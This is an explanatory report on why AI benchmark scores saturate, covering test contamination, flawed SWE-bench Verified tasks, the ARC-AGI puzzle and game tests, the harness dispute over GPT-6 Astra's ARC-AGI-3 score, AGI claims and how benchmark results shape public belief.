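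Scores rising together across benchmarks are weaker evidence of general improvement than they seem. Any two scores that rise every year will be correlated, even if their causes are separate. A large developer can also work on mathematics, programming and reading at the same time, which would raise all three scores even if no single ability caused the gains.

Comparing models from the same period avoids part of this problem, but the rankings from different tests often agree poorly. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) report that benchmarks for similar skills can rank models in contradictory ways. They recommend the remedy in Hardt's essay, which is to give every model the same training before each test. Wang and Heckel show why this might help. The models they tested ranked very differently as released on two sets of mathematics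 problems, GSM8K and MathQA, but the rankings became much more alike after equal preparation.

The most likely interpretation is that the models differ in a shared mathematical ability, and that unequal preparation had partly hidden the differences. A correlation found after equal preparation is stronger evidence of general ability than a plain correlation, because it removes unequal preparation as an explanation. But both tests were about mathematics, so their agreement is little evidence of whether a model that is better at mathematics will also be better at, say, legal work.

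Scores on different tests don't always rise together. GPT-6 Astra was far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests and almost level with it on others. General improvement alone would not easily produce such an uneven result, though differences in test difficulty could explain some of it.

Deveci and Ataman also note that scores often drop when a harder benchmark replaces an old one. They suggest that gains may reflect progress on particular benchmarks more than progress in reasoning. The drop doesn't show this, because harder questions would also lower the score of a model whose reasoning ability was perfectly general. A drop on new questions of equal difficulty would be much better evidence.

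### Leaked questions and fresh copies

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI created such a set of questions for GSM8K, called GSM1k (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*). It contains 1,205 new word problems in the same style. People wrote all the problems without help from AI, and the researchers kept them private. A model that had memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k.

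The comparison is only fair if the two sets are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways. They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and paid them for finding the odd one out. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k was probably no harder. Two older language models, trained only on data from before GSM8K came out, scored about the same on both sets.

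Some models, including most of the Phi and Mistral models, did worse on the new problems in GSM1k, by up to 8%. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's questions word for word also tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had memorised some of the test. But the leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop. Even the models with the largest drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, dropped by 6% but still solved more than half of GSM1k.

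The leading models may have had cleaner training data, or they may have become good enough at arithmetic that leaked answers no longer mattered. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. The company is unlikely to have removed the test questions from the training data for its largest model alone.

*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) gives some experimental support for this. The researchers trained models on data that contained known numbers of copies of a mathematics test. In larger models, the advantage from the leaked copies shrank when training included plenty of fresh data. The models in this comparison were tiny by current standards, with between 34 million and 93 million parameters.

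Contamination is still a problem. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by asking them to fill in hidden parts of test questions. All three succeeded much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. This suggests that they had been trained on some of the old questions, although the old questions may also be easier to guess.

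*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found more direct evidence in base models. Across 20 benchmarks, some of these models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that the researchers had not shown them. When the researchers gave no credit for such questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed. This correction may be too severe, because a model that has memorised an answer may also be able to work it out.

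Contamination can greatly distort comparisons, especially between weaker models. But it doesn't explain why GSM8K saturated, since the best models did about as well on problems they could not have seen.

### Tests that start just out of reach

Test makers want a benchmark that leaves room for improvement, so they choose tasks that current models fail. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) reports advice from Ofir Press, the creator of SWE-bench. Press considers a benchmark dead if the best model already scores 80% at release, and says the best models should start between 0.1% and 10%.

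A low starting score doesn't show how far models are from solving a benchmark's tasks. If the benchmark's makers look for the easiest questions that models still get wrong, a small general improvement can solve many of them at once. The public then sees the score rise from nearly 0% to 80% in a year or two, which looks like a huge advance. To avoid this, Press recommends making questions so hard that models would still score zero even if they became three times better.

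Choosing questions that a model got wrong also produces a false gain when the model is retested. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly. The test makers ask every question once and keep the roughly 700 that the model fails. Its first score on those questions is zero by definition. If the test makers ask them again, the same model will get about 30% right.

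Humanity's Last Exam chose its questions in a similar way. This effect could explain some of the early gains, but it can't explain the rise from below 10% to roughly 50% unless the first models were already close to solving many of the questions.

This kind of selection also affects counts of solved and unsolved tests. Deveci and Ataman's study included 25 benchmarks on which none of the models studied had reached 80%, and 23 of them came out in 2024 or 2025. That fits the idea that developers use tests up quickly, but two practices would make unsolved tests look newer even if the pace of progress had not changed. Test makers had chosen many of the new tests because models failed them, and companies had stopped reporting some older tests after doing well on them.

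### Flawed questions and SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified had problems with both its tasks and contamination. In each of its 500 tasks, a model has to change an open-source project's code to solve a real problem, and hidden tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and removed those in which they found faults.

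In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test had caused the slowdown. Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

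Many of the hidden tests were too narrow. One task was to improve a tool that draws diagrams of code. Solutions could pass only if they contained a function called get_annotation, a name that wasn't in the task description. Other tests were too broad and checked for features that weren't in the description. In one case the original programmer had fixed three problems at once. The description covered only one of them, but the tests checked all three.

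About 82 of these 138 tasks were flawed, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other task would score about 84%, so the best score of 80.9% was already close to the practical limit. Anyone who took the slowdown as a sign that AI was getting stuck at programming would have been blaming the models for a fault in the test. Reaching the median forecast of 88% for the end of 2025 would have required solving some of the flawed tasks.

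Models could exceed this limit if they had already learned the answers. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called edit_only, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from the project's release notes.

OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models and test what they had memorized about the tasks. All three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's identification number.

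OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful gains in real software development. The audit gives good reason to distrust differences of a few points between scores near 80%, but it doesn't measure how many points came from memorization, so it can't show that the latest gains were worthless. OpenAI also says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress after its release, and the audit gives no reason to dismiss the earlier rise in scores.

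OpenAI recommended another test, SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and less serious signs of contamination. OpenAI competes on these tests, so it has an interest in which ones people use. But the faulty tasks are public, so other researchers can check them.

Other benchmarks have had similar faults, as Epoch AI's audit of FrontierMath showed. If a test has many flawed questions and no one audits it, people can mistake low scores for evidence that AI can't do the task.

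### Telling targeted effort from general progress

A single rising score fits any of these explanations except flawed questions. To tell them apart, researchers need scores on other questions. The table shows the expected results if one cause produced most of the rise.

| Main cause of the higher score | New questions of the same kind | A different test of the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Score holds up | Score rises too |
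| Targeted effort | Score holds up | Little or no rise |
| Contamination | Score falls | Little or no rise |

The leading models' results on GSM1k rule out memorised answers as the main reason for their high GSM8K scores, but they do not rule out practice. A model that had practised on hundreds of thousands of word problems would do equally well on both benchmarks, because both contain the same kind of problem.

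Tests that differ in kind from the benchmark are better at showing how much of a score comes from practice on it. In the SQuAD experiments by Miller, Krauth and colleagues, for example, questions about product reviews showed how much of the systems' skill was specific to encyclopedia articles, which new questions about Wikipedia would not have shown.

Researchers can also test why a model leads by giving its rivals the same training on the task. If the lead disappears, it probably came from targeted effort. If it survives, as DeepSeek-R1-Distill's did, the model probably has an advantage that a little training can't supply. Researchers need access to the models' internal settings to do this training, and companies with closed models rarely allow it.

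When such access is impossible, the timing of score gains can help show whether developers targeted a test. If they did, scores on it should start to rise faster after its release than scores on comparable tests. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) compares benchmarks to look for scores that become inflated after a test comes out. Such comparisons are difficult because test makers often release a benchmark just as models are becoming able to attempt it.

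An experiment could avoid this difficulty. Test makers would create several kinds of task on which current models score equally well, publish a random selection of those kinds and keep the rest secret. After a year or two, they would run the latest models on all of them. The gain on the secret tasks would show how much models had improved without targeted effort or contamination, and any extra gain on the published tasks would be the combined effect of those two. Testing the models on new questions of the published kinds would then separate the two effects, because targeted effort would still raise scores when memorised answers were no longer useful.

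Achievements outside benchmarks are also evidence of progress. GPT-5.6 Sol could not have memorised its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, because there was no existing proof to memorise. OpenAI may well have worked hard to make the model good at mathematics, so the proof is not evidence of progress in every field. But it does show that the rise in mathematics scores came with an ability to do new mathematics.

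### When saturation means that AI has mastered the task

Akhtar and colleagues don't treat saturation as a failure. If a benchmark is a valid test of a clearly defined task, scores near the ceiling may mean models can do the task. The conclusions readers can draw depend on how narrow the task is and whether the scores hold up on new questions.

GSM8K comes close to meeting these conditions. By June 2024 the best models scored over 95%, and GSM1k showed that leading models could solve new problems of the same kind. It is reasonable to say that they had mostly mastered grade-school word problems, though not mathematical reasoning in general.

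SWE-bench Verified doesn't meet the conditions, even though the best models were close to its practical limit, because flawed tests had created much of that limit and models had memorized some of the solutions. LiveBench, with a score of 79%, doesn't meet them either, regardless of its index, because the models were still making many mistakes.

Even a valid and saturated test may be too coarse for someone who needs a reliable system. A model that gets five out of 500 questions wrong scores 99%, but its true error rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.3%. A company that handles a million of them a year could therefore get anywhere from roughly 3,000 to 23,000 wrong answers. A larger test could narrow the range, and repeated attempts would show whether the model fails on the same questions each time or makes occasional mistakes on all of them.

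## The ARC-AGI tests, named after general intelligence

In 2019 François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published a set of visual puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. In the accompanying paper, he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what the learner already knows and how much practice it has had. Suppose two programs with the same starting knowledge learn to play a card game equally well, one after 20 hands and the other after 20 million. The first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

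An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The table shows an invented puzzle, with each grid cut down to one column and its cells listed from top to bottom.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | red, empty, empty | empty, empty, red |
| Example 2 | red, blue, empty | empty, red, blue |
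| Puzzle | green, empty, red, empty | ? |

The rule is that coloured squares fall to the bottom and stay in order, so the answer is empty, empty, green, red. Turning the column upside down would also explain Example 1, but not Example 2, where it would put blue above red. Different puzzles have different rules, so memorising old answers helps little with new ones. Solvers need no language or school knowledge, only basic ideas about objects, numbers and space that people acquire as small children.

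The test was originally called ARC. By 2024, when Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a competition called ARC Prize, its name had become ARC-AGI. The puzzles were still coloured grids, but the new name could lead someone who had never seen them to mistake a high score for a high degree of general intelligence.

### From 0% to 87.5%, then down to 3%

Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's summary of early language models' scores on ARC-AGI, which rose from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. Over those years, language models went from a research curiosity to products that millions of people used for writing and programming. The nearly flat scores showed a real weakness at unfamiliar puzzles, but they were a poor guide to how useful the models were becoming.

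In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles that ARC Prize had kept off the internet, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. The standard error on 100 puzzles is about 4 points, so luck can't explain a rise from 5%. Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public puzzles, which ARC Prize publishes for training. The hidden puzzles were different, but some of o3's gain may have come from practice with the format.

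ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) also announced a successor, ARC-AGI-2, which would keep the same format but use puzzles that are easy for people and harder for AI. It came out in March 2025. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, the released version of o3 scored about 3% a month later at its medium reasoning setting, while people averaged 60%.

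The new puzzles were harder and OpenAI had changed the model since December, so the drop from 75.7% to 3% doesn't mean that o3 had become worse. But judging by the human average, ordinary people could still solve many of the new puzzles, so o3 was much further from human ability than its December scores had suggested.

ARC Prize also tried the highest reasoning settings, but the models didn't respond to most of the puzzles. OpenAI's o4-mini answered only 11 of 120 and got two of those right, or 18%. Counting the missing answers as wrong would give 1.7%. In *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*, ARC Prize asks people not to report such results, because the few puzzles a model answers may not be typical.

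The 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 attracted 1,455 teams, and the best entry scored 24%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*. Competitors could use at most $50 of computing for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*.

Commercial models had no such limit and soon overtook the competitors. In TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), Knoop dates the saturation of ARC-AGI-2 to the coding agents of late 2025. He was using the term saturation loosely, since Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, written after ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, still showed no model at 90% on ARC-AGI-2. By September, OpenAI listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 95.0%.

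Knoop argues that the tests have predictive power because they expose gaps in AI's abilities before closing those gaps becomes commercially useful. Some evidence supports this. The jump on the original test came with reasoning models, which became central to the industry in 2025, and the rise on ARC-AGI-2 came with coding agents. But these are only two cases, and Knoop picked them out afterwards. The scores also did not predict how useful GPT-4o already was when it scored 5%.

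### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 on 25 March 2026. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, told Push to Talk that a test of fixed questions can't capture how people learn by interacting with the world. The new test therefore consists of games that players have to work out by experiment.

The foundation hired eleven game developers to make the 135 games. They tested each game on people who had never seen it, and reworked it if nobody could win. The public can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize uses another 55, the "semi-private" set, to test commercial models, and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition.

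Scores depend on how many actions the player needs as well as on whether it finishes. According to commenters on the launch of *ARC-AGI-3*, the scoring rule compares the model's actions with those of a person and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the model needed 100, the model gets

(10/100)² = 0.01,

or 1% for that level. A model that finished every level with 3.6 times the human number of actions would score only about 8%. A low score can therefore come from slow success as well as from failure, and a score of 62.7% doesn't mean that a model won 62.7% of the games.

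The commenters objected to this rule and to the choice of human. They said the standard at launch was the second-best first attempt on each level, which is much more demanding than an average player's performance. Chollet replied on Hacker News that the scoring was meant to discount brute-force attempts. That aim is consistent with his definition of intelligence, since trying every possible move isn't efficient learning, but his reply doesn't address the complaint about the human standard.

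ARC Prize (2026) announced the test with the words "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The 100% meant that people had solved every game, though an individual player would usually score much less. OpenAI later estimated from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. That was still far above the best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.5%.

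People at ARC Prize disagreed about how long the test would last. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer the foundation hired for it, told Push to Talk that he expected only a completely new kind of system to saturate the test. He didn't think current methods would succeed, even with more money and computing power. In a February post quoted on Hacker News, Chollet had expected saturation in "about one year", and sooner if the big companies directly targeted the test, as he believed they had with ARC-AGI-2.

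Scores rose within months, from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In August the chip company Nvidia reported 100% on the 25 public games, using its own system built around Opus 5. That was weaker evidence than a score on hidden games, because developers can study the public ones. Astra's results on the semi-private games followed on 3 September. Franzen reports that OpenAI credited Astra's abilities to large-scale training on data and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Donkers had thought these methods insufficient, though OpenAI was now using them at greater scale.

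### Why OpenAI objected to the standard harness

Sol's 7.8% puzzled OpenAI's engineers because Sol had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* and, in its public demonstrations, had beaten a daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after Sol's training data ended. When they read the records of its ARC games, they saw that it thought for a long time about each move and made little progress.

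They blamed two features of the standard harness. A reasoning model writes private notes before it acts, and the harness deleted those notes after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief comments, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so in long games Sol no longer had access to its early discoveries.

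OpenAI built its own harness, which kept the private reasoning and summarised long records instead of cutting them off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that testing with this harness was fairer because ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, use the same two settings.

ARC Prize had deliberately kept its harness simple. Giving every model the same minimal software makes the models easier to compare and their weaknesses easier to see. Kamradt also told Push to Talk that a smarter model should need less help, and that an AGI would need no harness at all. The foundation didn't want to credit a model for strategies that a person had written into its instructions.

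Letting a model keep its own reasoning from one move to the next is different from giving it strategies, because it gives the model no advice about the games. People also remember their thoughts between moves. Kamradt had already said that features "behind the API", the interface through which outside programmers use a model, were acceptable if the company offered them to the public and had not designed them for ARC. That rule seems to allow a model to keep its reasoning.

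Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general-purpose settings fair if every customer can use them. He saw "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought it acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

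The standard harness is still useful because it measures how well a model performs when it can keep only the notes it chooses to write. Astra performed far better than Sol under this constraint, scoring 62.7%. OpenAI's harness is more informative about what a customer can get the model to do.

### Astra's scores, costs and moves

OpenAI's launch table listed Astra's score of 99.9%, obtained with OpenAI's own harness, beside Sol's 7.8%, obtained with the standard harness. The comparison therefore mixed the effects of a better model and better software.

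A fairer comparison needs four numbers. OpenAI estimated on launch day that Sol would score roughly 30% with the harness Astra had used, according to a reader who quoted the announcement.

| Model | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | about 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Changing the model from Sol to Astra adds about 55 points with the standard harness and 70 with OpenAI's. Changing from the standard harness to OpenAI's adds about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Both the harness and the model affect the score a great deal, but the model has the larger effect. The Next Web's headline, that the number "came from a harness, not the model", overcorrects for the original mistake.

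The Next Web points out that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". This was 34 points higher than its score with the standard harness and maximum effort. In the games it won under both harnesses, Astra used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's and ran about 3.7 times as fast.

Higher-scoring runs also cost less. The 62.7% run cost $26,098, and the 99.9% run cost $18,817. With the standard harness, the medium-effort run cost $48,090 and scored only 38.6%. A model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves, so it makes fewer requests and often uses less text overall.

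Astra still costs much more per game than a person would. If the runs covered all 55 semi-private games, the 99.9% run cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize describes human sessions of an hour and a half in which people tried nine games. At a wage of $20 an hour, a person would cost $3.33 a game, about a hundredth as much as Astra. In its own comparison, ARC Prize counts only the electricity that a brain would use, which comes to less than a tenth of a cent per game. This is hardly fair, because Astra's price also covers computers, staff and profit.

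In its maximum-effort run with OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested player on 96% of levels, and Buntz reports an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level. The median player is an easier standard than the second-best player, whom the critics described at launch. Even so, using about half as many actions as a typical person on unfamiliar games is remarkable.

ARC Prize also looked at how Astra played and found that it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules, and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. In one game, Astra recorded the level, the direction of a rotating hub and the lengths of the moving parts, then matched each operation to a control. This looks much more like working out a game than trying moves at random.

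These results satisfy only part of Chollet's definition. Astra learned each game in few moves, but its training had already given it far more experience than any person gets in a lifetime. The games are designed to make that experience less useful by avoiding language and facts, but they can't remove it. OpenAI says the two harness settings don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3, which leaves open whether the model had practised on similar games. If it had, some of what looks like fast learning would be existing skill.

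### Who called Astra AGI

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on 3 September with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The company didn't officially call Astra AGI (Android Authority, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*).

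OpenAI's written announcement doesn't claim that the company has reached AGI, and the letters appear only in the names of the ARC tests. The opening paragraph reports the ARC-AGI-3 score, along with 98% on the hardest set of FrontierMath problems and 100% on ExploitBench. The announcement also quotes Kamradt, who said that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", though a quick reader could easily miss that he was referring only to the benchmark.

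It isn't clear how much Brockman's remark depended on the score. The OpenAI president was evidently thinking about the result when Astra came out, since he commented that "arc-agi-3 is now saturated". But Fried's report of the briefing describes Astra's work in software and science and doesn't mention the test. The Next Web goes beyond this evidence in writing that OpenAI declared the AGI era "on the strength of a 99.9% score".

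Much of the connection between the score and AGI came from the press. The Next Web called the result OpenAI's "AGI number" in its headline and "Astra's AGI score" in its page title, although the article criticised how others had used it. In China, a summary on Huxiu's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Astra，称其具备AGI级能力并开启新时代* (2026) said OpenAI saw the score as landmark evidence of the AGI era. It compared Astra's 99.9% with a human average of 48%, which was OpenAI's estimate for a different set of games. It also said Astra had risen from 0.51% half a year earlier, but the best score at that time, about 0.5%, belonged to Claude Opus 4.6.

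Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* went further than OpenAI had. The consultancy wrote that ARC-AGI-3 had gone from unsolvable to solved in six months, and that the first of its own four stages of AGI was now arriving. Forrester defines a system at that stage as one that works effectively in a specific field under close supervision, which is a much lower standard than ARC Prize's definition of AGI.

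ARC Prize called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" and a milestone worth celebrating, but did not claim it was AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and puzzle games are a strange test of that. GDPval, the company's own benchmark of professional tasks, would have been more relevant. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials gave no GDPval result. EconoTimes (2026) concludes that the ARC scores do not settle whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition.

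The announcement did include other tests of practical work. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. Neither result comes with a human baseline, so the scores can't show whether Astra outperforms people at these tasks, let alone at most paid work.

### What failing and passing can show

Before Astra, people at ARC Prize used the test mainly to argue that AI had not reached AGI. Donkers told Push to Talk that saturation would not mean that AGI had arrived, but that an unsolved test was strong evidence that it hadn't. The argument runs:

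1. An AGI can learn any skill that people can, as efficiently as they do.
2. People can learn these games.
3. So an AGI would do about as well as people on them.
4. This system does much worse.
5. So this system is not an AGI.

Since an AGI would do well at these games, a low score shows that a system isn't one. A high score doesn't show that it is, because a system could be good at puzzle games and poor at many other things. Similarly, every qualified pilot can read an altimeter, but someone who can read one may never have flown a plane.

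A low score counts against a system only if the system had a fair chance on the test. Sol's official score of 7.8% was low partly because software deleted its reasoning. With better software, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, much closer to the estimated human average of 48% but still below it.

Most humans would fail a standard for AGI that required the 100% ARC Prize gives for humans. The average person scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2 and perhaps 48% on the public games of ARC-AGI-3. A fair standard for "as well as people" is closer to those averages. Astra passed that standard on ARC-AGI-3 with either harness, unless the semi-private games are much easier for people than the public ones.

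Finally, the argument uses ARC Prize's definition of general intelligence. A low ARC score would not show that a system fails to meet OpenAI's, which concerns paid work.

A high score still removes a reason to think that a system falls short of people, and it makes some specific predictions about current AI, such as Donkers's, untenable. ARC Prize considers Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation, the ability to deal with situations unlike those in training. The foundation claims no more than that, because the games are much more tightly defined than real-world problems.

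Gary Marcus, who had criticised the presentation of o3, made a similar distinction in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He called Astra's result "great and impressive" but said it was not proof of AGI "despite the name of the task". He expected many problems with open-ended work and the best performance in fields where answers are easy to check.

Some evidence supported that expectation. Buntz describes an experiment from before Astra's release in which AI agents with budgets of $3,000 spent six days doing research. They wrote complete papers, but they kept pursuing weak hypotheses and made poor use of reviewers' comments, and the papers received reject scores. Astra also achieved things that no puzzle score could have shown. It helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best result of 240. This fits Marcus's prediction,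 because a proof is easy to check compared with most research, but it is also an original contribution to mathematics.

### Whether ARC Prize moved the goalposts

ARC Prize has twice released a harder ARC test as AI models caught up with the previous one. After ARC-AGI-3 launched, a member of the Future Timeline forum predicted in the thread *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* that once language models did well on it, Chollet would accuse companies of gaming the test and release ARC-AGI-4. The member wrote that, in a bad scenario, this cycle and the arguments about it would go on for 25 years. Another member replied that the plan had always been to keep making tests until one measured reasoning properly.

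Judging by the published record, ARC Prize has mostly not moved the goalposts, in the sense of changing what counts as success after somebody has succeeded. Its stated aim is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, and a test of that gap has to change as AI improves. Chollet's definition of intelligence has stayed much the same since 2019.

The timing also supports the foundation. It announced ARC-AGI-2 in the same report in which it celebrated o3's success, and it was already previewing ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025, when the best models still did badly on ARC-AGI-2. Before Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had said that doing so would not be proof of AGI. Afterward, it praised the result instead of accusing OpenAI of gaming the test.

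Some of its publicity invited the complaint, though. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 458 people, said: "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A reader could reasonably expect that once AI matched the people in the dataset, it would no longer be evidence that we don't have AGI. Putting "AGI" in the name of every test encourages the same expectation.

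That expectation is partly right. While models did much worse than people on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize could cite a measured gap, but it no longer can, at least for Astra with OpenAI's harness. Knoop's statement that "we lack evidence" for AGI is a weaker claim than saying there is evidence against it. The foundation may well be right that Astra isn't AGI, but its reasons now concern the open-endedness of the real world, which ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure.

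ARC-AGI-4 could make the charge more serious. ARC Prize says it is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make better AI systems. Earlier ARC tests used tasks that ordinary people find easy, so failing them was good evidence of a gap between AI and people. But most people can't improve an AI system or make an original discovery. If ARC-AGI-4 required such things, a model could fail it and still match a typical person at everything the test measured. Anyone citing that failure as evidence against AGI would then need a different human baseline, such as the best researchers, and a more demanding definition of AGI.

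## What is known about how test results change people's beliefs

Someone who saw ARC-AGI-3 described as "the AGI test" could have concluded that AGI had arrived, and might then have reconsidered their career. Worries about such effects combine three separate claims: people see benchmark results, infer too much from them, and then change their expectations or behaviour. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a person can see a score and ignore it, or draw a sensible conclusion from it.

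### Whether people see the scores

Companies highlighted at least one benchmark when announcing 112 of the 139 model releases from 2025 that Baack and colleagues examined. Many people rarely use AI, so they hear about it mostly from others. In a survey of 2,000 US adults by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, 44% had used AI minimally or not at all.

Research on news coverage gives some reason to think that company claims reach the public with little challenge. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews studies from several countries. In a 2018 study of British news, nearly 60% of articles about AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Most of the studies it reviews predate ChatGPT, so they can't show how journalists treat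 the scores of current models.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit dispute the idea that journalists have systematically hyped AI. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they studied coverage between June 2020 and September 2023 in three newspapers, from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. The coverage presented AI's impact as unavoidable but its course as uncertain. Magalhães still thinks this sense of inevitability served technology companies' interests. A sense of inevitability could also raise readers' expectations without any benchmark scores, which makes the effect of scores hard to isolate.

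*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found little grandiose language in 208 articles that three leading American newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022. More than half of the articles mentioned shortcomings of AI. But the tone varied with who was quoted. Benefits dominated in 71% of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 46% of those that also quoted others, and 12% of those that quoted nobody with a stake.

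These percentages don't prove that the choice of sources changed the tone. An article about a new product will naturally quote its makers, while one about police surveillance may not. The media studies examined tone and sources, not how often readers come across a benchmark score. Many people have probably seen a claim that AI beats humans at something, but these studies can't show how many have, or whether they remember it.

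### What people infer from one answer

Someone who sees an AI system answer a physics question correctly has to guess what else it can do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls the pattern in such guesses the *human generalization function*. This function takes a question, the system's answer to it and a second question, and returns the person's belief that the system will answer the second question correctly.

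To measure it, the researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a particular question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

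When the researchers paired questions at random, people usually didn't change their estimates. To find more pairs that changed people's minds, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would do so, and then used more of those. The full collection therefore overstates how readily people generalise. In a final set of 492 pairs, 43% changed the majority's belief, but two-thirds of that set came from the 1% of pairs that BERT had rated most likely to do so.

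This is evidence that people do not take every success as a sign of general ability. Opinion polls also suggest that people distinguish between abilities. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 US adults to compare AI with humans. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better and 18% said it was worse. The figures were 33% and 28% for complex reasoning, and 25% and 37% for creativity.

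People made mistakes in predicting whether a model would solve a problem when it looked closely related to one they had seen the model solve. In one problem, members of a football team swap positions and the model has to say who ends up where. People who saw a model solve it became more confident that the model would solve a nearly identical one, which would have been a reasonable inference about a person. But Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, solved the first problem and failed the second.

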